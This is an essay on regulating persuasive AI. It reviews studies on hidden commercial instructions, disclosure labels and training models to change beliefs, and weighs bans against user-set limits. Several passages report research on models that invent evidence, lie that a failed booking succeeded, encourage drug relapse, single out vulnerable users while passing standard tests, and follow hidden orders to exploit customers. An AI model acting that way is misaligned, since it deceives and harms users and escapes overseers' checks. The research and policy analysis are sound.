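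It is hard for a user to prove from the conversation alone that an AI adviser has a hidden instruction. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on everyday choices between two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The researchers recorded which option each model recommended by itself, then instructed it to promote the other one. Fourteen models complied, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles as a reason to take the worse offer. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

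Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors on the replies. Given the customer's message and the reply, the best detector distinguished pushes that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary salesmanship with 83% accuracy. Telling whether the company had ordered a push was much harder when the model had instructions to hide its goal. Given one push that the company had ordered and one that the model had made unprompted, a detector picked the ordered one only 53 to 61% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Two people who tried a small sample of hidden cases were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the detector's score to 84% on models it hadn't seen, but an auditor won't always have examples of the hiding style a company uses.

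Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up a goal instead of inferring it. The register could also hold political and moral instructions. A company that left one out would break a clear rule, regardless of how the instruction affected users.

### Whether people discount what they know to be biased

Disclosing whose interests an AI adviser serves protects a user directly only if it changes how she treats the advice. The best test of AI labels found no such change. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that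 a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Everyone rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it might have removed a point or two of the effect, but almost certainly not most of it. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

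Other experiments have produced different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, the AI label barely reduced persuasiveness when the AI had tailored the message to the reader's personality. If that holds generally, labels will be least effective against the personal persuasion that worries Barnes.

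Supporters of disclosure can reply that these experiments tested only labels saying that an AI wrote the message. Such a label gives readers little reason to think the message is slanted, and the one Gallegos and colleagues used even described the AI as an expert. A notice that a meat producer had paid for the advice would give readers a definite reason to doubt it, much as sponsorship notices do on television.

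Experiments with human advisers suggest that even such a notice can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid people to guess the value of coins in a jar accurately. Each guesser got advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. When the researchers paid advisers for accurate guesses, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When they paid advisers for high guesses and kept this secret, the average suggestion was about $20. When they disclosed this payment to the guessers, it was about $24. The guessers discounted the advice too little to offset this increase, so their own guesses rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it.

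The researchers suggest that an adviser may exaggerate because he expects the listener to discount his advice, or because he feels that giving fair warning has freed him from the duty to be impartial. An AI probably wouldn't feel this, though the staff who write its instructions might. But exaggeration can arise without any such feeling. If a developer trains a system to persuade people who have already read a disclosure, the training will reward whatever overcomes their caution.

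Supporters answer that real advisers face consequences that a stranger in a laboratory doesn't, such as a damaged reputation or a penalty. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, agree that experiments conflict, but they think the favourable ones are less realistic, because disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research showing that doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic, after a Massachusetts law made drug companies' payments to doctors public. The similar federal law of 2012 had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors.

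The Massachusetts result suggests that the case for disclosure rests better on public pressure than on the hope that each user will correct for bias. Publishing a payment can embarrass the doctor who took it and give journalists and regulators something to act on, even if patients never read the list. A public register of chatbots' sponsors and instructions could work the same way.

Disclosure may help the user more if she also gets a second opinion. In later experiments reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Nobody can certify which adviser is unbiased on a moral question, but the woman could still ask a second chatbot whose maker has no ties to the meat trade and see which studies about hens the first one left out.

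## The case for banning AI trained to change beliefs

A developer can obey every disclosure rule and still train its system to be as persuasive as possible, even to people who have read the disclosure. A ban on training AI to change beliefs would stop this. Regulators would check what the developer rewarded the system for, so they would not have to judge each message it sends. Developers keep records of these rewards, such as reward code and training logs.

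Messages are much harder to judge. The trouble Jiang and colleagues' detectors had with hidden instructions showed this, and messages about values are even harder. A rule about training avoids this problem. A developer who breaks it does so before the first user opens the app, so nobody has to prove that the system harmed the woman with doubts about meat.

### How training for belief change works

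The developer picks a position, such as "there is nothing wrong with eating meat". A listener rates how much she agrees with it from 0 to 100, talks with the system, and then rates it again. The reward is the difference between her two ratings. Over many conversations, training makes the replies that earned high rewards more likely. Nobody has to tell the system how to persuade, and the developer may not know which techniques it has learned. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can already beat champion debaters at this kind of written persuasion.

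When Barnes estimated the cost of such training in 2021, she assumed that the developer would pay people to chat. Researchers can now use a second language model as the listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn, using the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The reward then depends on both the effect of each remark and the outcome of the whole conversation.

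A developer can also get some of the persuasive gain from training without changing the model. The system drafts a dozen replies, another model predicts how much each would change the listener's beliefs, and the system sends the one with the highest score. A ban would have to cover this kind of selection too.

A small calculation shows why the reward matters so much. Suppose a system can make two arguments for the meat producer's position. The honest one moves people 3 points on average, and the misleading one, which contains a false claim, moves them 5. The system starts by using each half the time. Many training methods keep a system fairly close to its starting behaviour, and their ideal result weights each option by the exponential of its reward divided by a constant. If the constant is 2, the probability of the misleading argument becomes

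e^(5/2) / (e^(3/2) + e^(5/2)) ≈ 0.73

The system now misleads people 73% of the time, though nobody asked it to. If the developer subtracts a penalty of 4 for inaccuracy, the misleading argument is worth only 1 point, and its probability falls to

e^(1/2) / (e^(3/2) + e^(1/2)) ≈ 0.27

The constant determines how strongly training shifts the system's choices. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, the system would choose the misleading argument 98% of the time without the penalty and 2% of the time with it. The penalty also depends on how many false claims the checker catches. If it catches only half, the average penalty is 2, so the two arguments are equally rewarding and the system goes back to using each half the time.

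### What persuasion training does to accuracy

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained real models in much this way, using records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and gave its likelihood of convicting after each of three rounds. The reward was the rise in that likelihood, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

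When a juror started at a 10% likelihood of conviction, the larger of the two main prosecutor models raised it by 37 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same steps, the prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. Although the models had practised only as prosecutors, they also made up more claims when they played someone selling a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

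The researchers then tried to train persuasive models that would behave better. Explaining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on, and the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was off limits just before using it. Penalizing each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting the number by more than half. But the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, and the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, far less than without it. The best results came from showing the models clean examples written by a stronger model before applying the penalty.

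The researchers found that the models often failed to identify their own fabrications as false, and got worse at this as training continued. When the researchers trained them to spot fabrications, the models became nearly perfect at it but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A law against knowingly deceiving users would be difficult to apply to such a system because a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge, which a ban on the reward would not require.

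The jurors in these trials were language models, which may be persuaded by arguments that wouldn't persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a set of 707. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

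The team used 56,283 of these conversations to train a model that predicts belief change, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This method added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 points. It raised the effect of one model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average. When the researchers instead trained the open-source models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points, but persuasiveness hardly changed.

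It isn't clear that the false claims caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended much more on how many checkable claims a model made, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personal details about the listener added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive options would shift people by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. This may be because a model that has to make many claims runs out of accurate ones.

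If so, the calculation with the two arguments exaggerates the danger, since it assumes that the misleading argument is more persuasive. In the Old Bailey trials, invented evidence was among the tactics most closely associated with winning over the juror, although honest tactics such as logical argument also did well. Both studies still support the main argument for a ban, which is that rewarding a system for changing beliefs does not reward accuracy. Accuracy fell in both studies.

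### Persuasion by instruction

A company could avoid a ban on training by telling an ordinary model to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how well this works in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI told to argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the fourth compared four newer models, which were all allowed to invent evidence.

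| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to stay accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Instructing the model to stay accurate cut its promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. The instruction did not significantly weaken the model's arguments against them, which lowered belief by 11 to 13 points in all three GPT-4o experiments. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't make the case it was told to make. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite side. GPT-5.2 did this most of the time without being told to be accurate.

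People who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than those who had heard the case against, so users' ratings could not be used to detect that they were being misled. In the first three experiments, the researchers followed up with a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. Belief fell below its starting level in the first two, the only ones of the three for which they report final ratings. This correction works only if the AI has made false claims to rebut.

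Accurate statements can also mislead. In the experiment with the accuracy instruction, even the most truthful quarter of the conversations raised belief by about 5 points. The model chose suggestive facts and left out the context, which psychologists call paltering. The chatbot that mentions only some of the studies about hens does the same thing.

Paltering also weakens the case for penalties. Suppose the system in the earlier calculation has a third argument, which uses only true but carefully selected facts and moves people 4 points. If the system starts by using all three arguments equally, training without a penalty makes it choose the selective one 31% of the time. A penalty of 4 on false claims raises that to 55%, because the selective argument contains no false claims to penalize. The penalty makes the system more accurate, but it also makes paltering the most common choice. Removing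 the reward for belief change removes the incentive for both false claims and paltering. A ban therefore has a clear advantage over a penalty for questions of value, where persuasion depends mostly on selection and emphasis.

A ban on training AI to change beliefs would still not stop companies from instructing a model to change them. A workable law would also need a rule on what companies may tell a model to do, and a register of instructions like the one Jiang and colleagues suggest would help enforce that rule.

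### Rewarding influence by accident

A developer may also unintentionally train a system to influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that differed in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Both differences are larger than those the researchers deliberately produced in the open-source models. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and nothing suggests that it meant to make the model more persuasive.

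Training AI on user approval is one likely route to manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a model that its developer had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Acting as a therapy chatbot, the model learned to encourage some users who said they wanted to take drugs again, because they gave a thumbs-up when it did. When ticket-booking software failed, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with them strongly, however extreme their views.

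The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else sensible answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model switched to another form of manipulation. It stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather.

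The users were simulated, and real people may reward such behaviour less often. But even if very few do, the 2% result suggests that a system can learn to identify them through training. People who depend heavily on a chatbot would be most at risk, such as someone who dreads a companion bot's disapproval. Rewarding a system for keeping users engaged creates a similar incentive, since a user who is afraid to leave also counts as engaged.

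Later work has added to the concern. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of persuasion about harmless topics and found that the models became more likely to persuade people on controversial and harmful ones without being asked. A year later, Wei and colleagues found a similar transfer from courtroom to nutrition advice. Flattery, the mildest product of training on approval, has also persisted in commercial systems. In October 2026 OpenAI changed the free version of GPT-6 to make it flatter users less, according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

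A developer with good intentions could also end up training its AI to persuade. Suppose a company wants its AI to get better at moral philosophy, so it has philosophers grade the quality of the AI's arguments. Without an answer key, they can grade only how convincing an argument is, so the training also rewards persuasion. The company could slip in arguments with a provable mistake and penalise the AI whenever the graders approve of one. This would teach the AI to avoid mistakes of that kind, but few moral disagreements depend on a provable mistake.

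A narrow ban would forbid only rewards that measure how far someone has moved towards a position chosen in advance. It would be easy to enforce from training records, but it would not cover accidental influence from training on thumbs-up ratings. A broad ban would forbid any reward that depends on how users react, but it would also rule out much of the ordinary training that makes assistants useful. It seems better to combine the narrow ban with a duty to test. A developer that trains on approval or engagement would have to measure how far its system shifts volunteers' views and publish the result, but could not use that measurement as a reward.

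Such tests would have to measure more than average behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful behaviour aimed at a few users shows up mainly in conversations like the ones used in training, and usually only the developer has those. Inspectors would therefore need access to the training data as well as the finished model.

### What developers forbid themselves

Leading developers already have written rules against manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The "red-line principles" in the October 2025 version stated that OpenAI would not let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy. The current version, which OpenAI introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values, including human agency.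 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as making people better able to understand things and choose for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

These rules mostly concern how a model behaves and what people use it for, whereas a ban would concern what the developer rewards in training. OpenAI has moved partly in that direction. In March, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that the Spec also contains commitments about what the company intends in training and how it limits deployment. One example it gives is a promise never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose. That promise covers only OpenAI's own products. The 2025 version of the Spec encouraged other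 companies that build on OpenAI's models to follow such principles but did not require them to, so a chatbot company sponsored by a meat producer could have declined.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the company asks its assistant Claude to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. Its account of honesty includes being "non-manipulative", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the document contains little about how Anthropic uses it in training. He also thinks it avoids the question of what happens when loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with keeping the public's trust. Both gaps matter here because a company could publish an excellent constitution and still reward other behavior in training.

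Written rules have been a poor guide to what models do. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, which ranged from cake being better than pie to kidnapping being good. GPT-4o-mini tried to persuade a user to attack strangers with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. In the later experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to, and GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 text that its models did not yet fully live up to it.

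Developers can change how willing their models are to persuade people. After Kowal and colleagues told Google what they had found, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade people on extreme topics. Outsiders can also check a model's answers against its developer's published rules, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated way to do so. But such an audit covers only the answers. To check a promise about training, an inspector needs the company's records, and getting them from every developer, or tracing who has retrained a model that anyone can download, would be a much larger job.

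### Hard cases

Some people change others' beliefs for a living and do a great deal of good. A ban has to allow their work, or at least not prevent too much of the good it does.

Suppose a health agency plans to train a chatbot to persuade smokers to quit, rewarding it based on how much their intention to quit increases. The narrow ban would forbid this. The agency's good purpose doesn't make the training safer, since the chatbot would be rewarded equally for an honest warning and an invented statistic. The agency could instead instruct an ordinary model to explain the risks accurately, and the results on conspiracy theories suggest that this can be an effective way to persuade people.

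The agency may also test five posters and keep the one that works best, as advertisers have long done. This also selects messages by how they change beliefs, but outlawing it would be absurd. The law could exempt cases where a person approves every message before anyone sees it. The public can read and criticise a few posters, whereas a chatbot writes something new for each smoker without anyone reviewing it first.

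A ban on AI trained to change beliefs could still allow AI tutors, even though good tutors constantly change what students believe. A developer can reward a tutor for how well its students do on a test marked against the right answers, so misleading them lowers the reward. A belief-change objective rewards movement towards a chosen position whether or not it is true. The two objectives are easy to tell apart in mathematics but harder in history or ethics, where whoever writes the answer key could covertly promote a doctrine. For ethics, a developer could reward the tutor when students can state the best case for several views, including ones they reject.

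A ban would do little harm to debunking. GPT-4o talked people out of conspiracy theories without special training, and did so nearly as well when it had to stay accurate. A system rewarded for lowering belief would also argue against true theories, which made up about 2% of the theories that participants named. A system that aims at accuracy could tell those participants they were right.

Therapy is the most difficult case for the ban. A patient who believes she is worthless may ask for help because she wants to stop believing it, and the treatment has failed if she still believes it afterward. Rewarding the AI for her approval after each session would be a mistake, given what the simulated therapy chatbot learned from approval. It would be better for her and her clinician to choose a measure before treatment, and for someone other than the provider to take it some weeks after treatment ends.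 This would still reward the AI for changing a belief, so the ban would need an exception for it.

The exception would apply only if the patient herself had named the belief and the direction of change. Her request would have to be specific, or companies would put a general request for persuasion into their terms of service and users would accept it by clicking a button. The exception would also be hard to limit to medicine. The woman who wants an AI to help her care more about animals is asking for much the same thing as the patient, though no doctor is involved. If the law lets her have it, she needs a way to say what she wants before the AI begins to influence her, and a way to withdraw her request that the AI can't talk her out of using.

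## The case for letting people set limits in advance

A ban would treat everyone alike, although people differ in how much they want an AI to challenge them. Supporters of prior consent would instead let each person permit or refuse a kind of influence before it begins. The woman with doubts about meat could invite arguments about animals but tell her assistant to leave her marriage alone. She would make this choice before the AI could change the values she based it on.

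### Settings a person could choose

The bluntest limit a person can set is a ban on a topic. A religious believer might forbid his assistant to argue against his faith. The assistant could easily decline to make the case for atheism, but he may later ask it how old the Grand Canyon is. If he believes for religious reasons that the Earth is a few thousand years old, an honest answer is an argument against his faith, so the assistant would need to be told whether he meant the ban to cover facts too.

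A milder setting allows argument only on request. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, calls a reply a "consent check" when the AI asks before offering an opinion, for instance whether the user wants advice or just a sounding board. A developer could require such a check on any subject the user has marked as sensitive. The assistant would have to ask sparingly, or people would agree out of habit, as they do with cookie notices.

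A waiting period lets people hear an AI's arguments but delays acting on them. The woman might arrange to be unable to give her savings to an animal charity until a month after the conversation that convinced her. This helps if the AI's influence fades within the month, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns only temporarily. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers used chatbots to move people's moral values in a chosen direction, and the change persisted. The delay would also do little good if she spent the month talking to the same chatbot.

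She might also name someone to consult before acting on a new conviction. Her brother has known her for years and could tell her whether she sounds like herself. But he has his own views about meat, and she would have to trust him not to use the role to push them on her.

### Advance directives and Ulysses contracts

Medicine already lets people make decisions for their later selves. In an advance directive, a patient states which treatments doctors may give her if she can no longer choose. A Ulysses contract goes further, because it binds someone who can still object. It is named after Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens even though their song will derange him. He blocks his crew's ears and has himself tied to the mast, so the crew can't hear him when he shouts orders that would kill them all. In psychiatry, a woman with bipolar disorder may agree while she is well that doctors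 should treat her during her next manic episode, even if she refuses treatment then.

These arrangements work because everyone agrees in advance which state is the impaired one. Ulysses expects to recover once he has passed the island. But someone whom an AI has talked out of his religion may reason as well as he ever did and never want his faith back. Dementia is a closer comparison in one respect, since the change is permanent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's earlier, competent wishes should govern her care after she develops dementia, even if she is then content and wants something else. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should serve the patient's present interests. But even Dworkin's argument doesn't give a person's earlier wishes authority over her later ones while she is still competent.

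The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case in which nobody is impaired. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals by then. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. When he asks her years later, the document does not settle whether she owes more to the young man she made the promise to or to the husband he has become.

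It would be better for a limit on persuasion to restrict the AI, not the person. A believer who set such a limit could still go to a library if he changed his mind. The limit would keep the assistant from starting an argument about his beliefs, and it might include a delay of a few days before he could lift it, so he didn't do so on impulse at the end of a long conversation.

### Whose judgement counts when values change

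Suppose the believer expects that hearing an AI's best arguments would make him lose his faith, and that he would be glad afterwards. He refuses to hear them today, but the person he would become would think he should have agreed.

A common test for whether it is acceptable to steer someone's choices is whether the person ends up better off "as judged by themselves". In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein find that this test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with their choice either way. The believer will approve of his filter if he keeps it, or of the arguments if they lead him to give up his belief. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), Richard Pettigrew points out that approval after such a change may only reflect the changed values, as it would for the woman whom a company had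 steered back to eating meat.

Paul's own work explains why the believer can't work out in advance which outcome is better. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what a new kind of life is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent can do this, and so can finding religion after a life of scepticism. In *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021) she applies the idea to open-mindedness. To judge fairly whether someone's life supports what they believe, one may have to imagine the world from their point of view, and doing so might permanently change how one weighs evidence. Unlike a man who keeps ice cream out of the house because he knows what it does to him and disapproves, the believer doesn't know what life without faith would be like, so he can't tell whether the change he fears would corrupt his judgment or improve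 it.

On Paul's account, the believer's fear is reasonable, and there is no neutral judge to overrule him. By the same reasoning, an atheist could reasonably refuse to spend a year in a monastery in case it converts him. However, her argument is about adopting another person's whole outlook, which demands more than reading a list of objections. It therefore gives the believer a better reason to refuse a companion bot that would draw him into another way of life than to refuse an answer about geology.

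In *Risking Belief*, the philosopher John Schwenkler (2020) asks when someone may refuse to hear an argument because its conclusion looks false. If a religious believer treats his faith as a fixed point, every change of mind will look like a loss, and Schwenkler rejects this as a general policy. But he also rejects the advice to hear everything and trust that the truth will win, because false views can seem reasonable to someone immersed in them. A secret agent who joins an extremist group, for example, has good reason to worry that its members will soften her opposition. The believer's decision should therefore depend on how the argument reaches him. He has more reason to avoid a system whose developer rewarded it for deconverting people than a friend who happens to disagree with him.

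In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire new values gradually and on purpose. She describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which she only half understands and expects to grasp properly once she has the value. On this view, the student is accountable to the standards of the person she is trying to become.

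Callard's idea can count for or against the believer's filter. If the believer is trying to deepen his faith, shutting out arguments may help him, as giving up distractions helps a novice monk. If he has begun to wonder whether he believes at all, the filter obstructs an effort of his own. A setting that allows argument on request suits both situations, since he decides when to begin. Callard's account gives less guidance if the believer has no wish to change and an AI changes him anyway. It also can't show that what someone aspires to is good, because a cult's recruits may work just as hard at acquiring its values.

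In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew would let the believer's different selves share the decision. Each outcome gets a score that combines the person's ratings of it at different times, with a weight for each self.

| Outcome | His rating now | Rating by the person he would then be |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the filter and his faith | 6 | 6 |
| He hears the arguments and loses his faith | 2 | 9 |

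If his present self has weight w and the later one has 1 − w, the filter scores 6 and losing his faith scores

2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Hearing the arguments is the better choice when w is below 3/7, or about 43%. The chance that the arguments will fail doesn't affect the comparison, because if they fail he is left at 6 anyway. Pettigrew allows people considerable freedom to choose their weights, so two believers in the same position could reasonably choose differently.

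The method assumes that one scale can measure both selves' satisfaction, and it is also vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose an AI left its converts so elated that the later self rated his new life at 20. Losing his faith would then score higher whenever w was below 78%, though his elation doesn't show whether the AI treated him fairly. The believer could give almost no weight to a self produced by manipulation, but he would first have to decide what counts as manipulation.

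### Filters that nobody reopens

The strongest objection to letting people set limits is that many would use them to avoid ever finding out that they were wrong. In Forethought's list of projects, Finnveden expects people to rely on AI assistants to choose what information reaches them. Some may ask for protection from correct views that they find reprehensible, and so lose the ability to change their minds. Communities may also press their members to adopt such filters, perhaps for some other stated purpose. He fears that such a society might not correct itself, because people would no longer have the judgement to see that they needed something better.

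The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris developed this worry in *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025). He sets aside several other disasters by assuming that AI systems do roughly what people want, no individual seizes power, and everyone can afford to live without working. In his scenario, governments neither force AI systems to show people diverse views nor leave people entirely free to build closed communities.

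The outside world then becomes more frightening. AI systems try out new cultural movements faster than human writers could, and manipulators find ordinary people worth studying as closely as they now study the very rich. Parents who want to protect their children are right to be afraid. Barnes had predicted that families would shield themselves, and Shlegeris adds that this shielding would become cheap and almost complete. A church could commission ten thousand novels that share its values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. Its children could learn calculus from an excellent tutor who never mentions evolution. Members of closed communities often lose out on jobs today, but this matters less if nobody needs a job. If medicine also ends ageing, the elders who wrote the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

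In one version, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI tells him that members will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it and lose it if they don't, then recommends filters and lessons that protect against doubt. Nobody has deceived him. Shlegeris's friends tend to reply that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He thinks most people would sooner give up that principle than a belief central to who they are, and would switch to another AI if theirs told them their faith was unfounded.

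One commenter doubted that the barriers would last, since most people would eventually talk to an honest chatbot that cared about them. Shlegeris answered that families would reasonably have their own AI monitor any conversation with an unfamiliar one. If that AI couldn't tell an honest critic from a swindler, it would block both.

Wei Dai proposed a more ambitious solution in the comments. He wants AI to support people's philosophical reasoning and correct its errors, based on a true theory of what good philosophical reasoning is. He calls the study of this question metaphilosophy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that there may not be time to do so without a pause in AI of perhaps several decades. A reply to his comment predicted that many people would judge any such theory by whether it contradicted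 their existing beliefs, and that the only tactics that could persuade them would work just as well for many other conclusions. Dai conceded that this was quite plausible, but hoped people might accept the theory before anyone had done the long calculations showing which of their beliefs it undermined. Another reply questioned whether a good theory exists at all.

Dai's hope also raises a problem of consent. If the believer accepts the theory only because he can't yet see where it leads, he would be agreeing to something he would refuse if he understood it. He might still have reason to agree, as people agree to a fair trial before they know the verdict, but only if he could see for himself that the procedure was fair.

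### The liberal reply

Liberals answer that adults may choose whom to listen to, even if they choose badly. A nun in an enclosed order gives up most outside argument, and few people want the state to expose her to it. In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Sunstein and Paul trace the "as judged by themselves" test to this tradition, which treats the chooser's judgement as final. Otherwise, someone would have to decide which refusals to overrule, and the people who held the sect members in *Riera Blume* were sure they were freeing them. Shlegeris shares some of this unease. When commenters suggested that AI systems would follow a mandated policy on how people should reflect, he objected that this seemed illiberal.

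The liberal case is much stronger for limits that people can undo. John Stuart Mill defended people's right to run their own lives badly, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that no one should be allowed to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A filter that its owner can never remove has the same fault. The law could let people choose any limit but make it lapse after a year unless they renewed it, like the expiring laws that MacAskill recommends. The filter could also keep a list of what it had blocked that its owner could read at any time.

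The believer may renew his filter every year and never open the list. A liberal can accept this when it affects only the believer, but the believer also votes. Shlegeris thinks society may end up giving votes only to people who were alive when advanced AI arrived, since otherwise power would go to whoever had the most descendants. Closed communities could then be an important voting bloc forever. Other citizens would have some claim to a hearing from him on matters that affect them, but not on his private faith.

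### Limits that parents set for children

A child who grows up behind a filter has not consented to it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and gives parents the right to guide them in a way that fits the child's developing abilities. Courts have given parents a lot of discretion. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children had told the court what she wanted.

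Parents have good reason to keep a ten-year-old away from a companion bot that profits from her attention, but less reason to ensure that she reaches adulthood without ever meeting an atheist. Until now, children in closed communities have come across outside ideas by accident, from a neighbour or a library book, and an AI that reads every message could prevent that. A parent's filter should therefore loosen as the child grows and end when she becomes an adult. She should also be able to talk to some adults outside the community without the filter monitoring the conversation. If she then chooses the same limits for herself, her choice deserves as much respect as the believer's.

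### Manipulated consent

Prior consent protects people only if nobody manipulates them into giving it. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, the legal scholar Jennifer Bard (2023) raises this problem for medical research. American law requires researchers to get informed consent from the people they study, and ethics boards must approve in advance everything they show to possible volunteers. An AI that adapts to each listener leaves the board with no fixed text to approve. It could appear to one person as a prominent scientist and to another as a film star, or copy the manner of someone the volunteer trusts. Drug companies have a strong motive to use such an AI because they struggle to recruit enough people. Bard wants the US government to ban persuasive AI from this work until more is known about how to control it.

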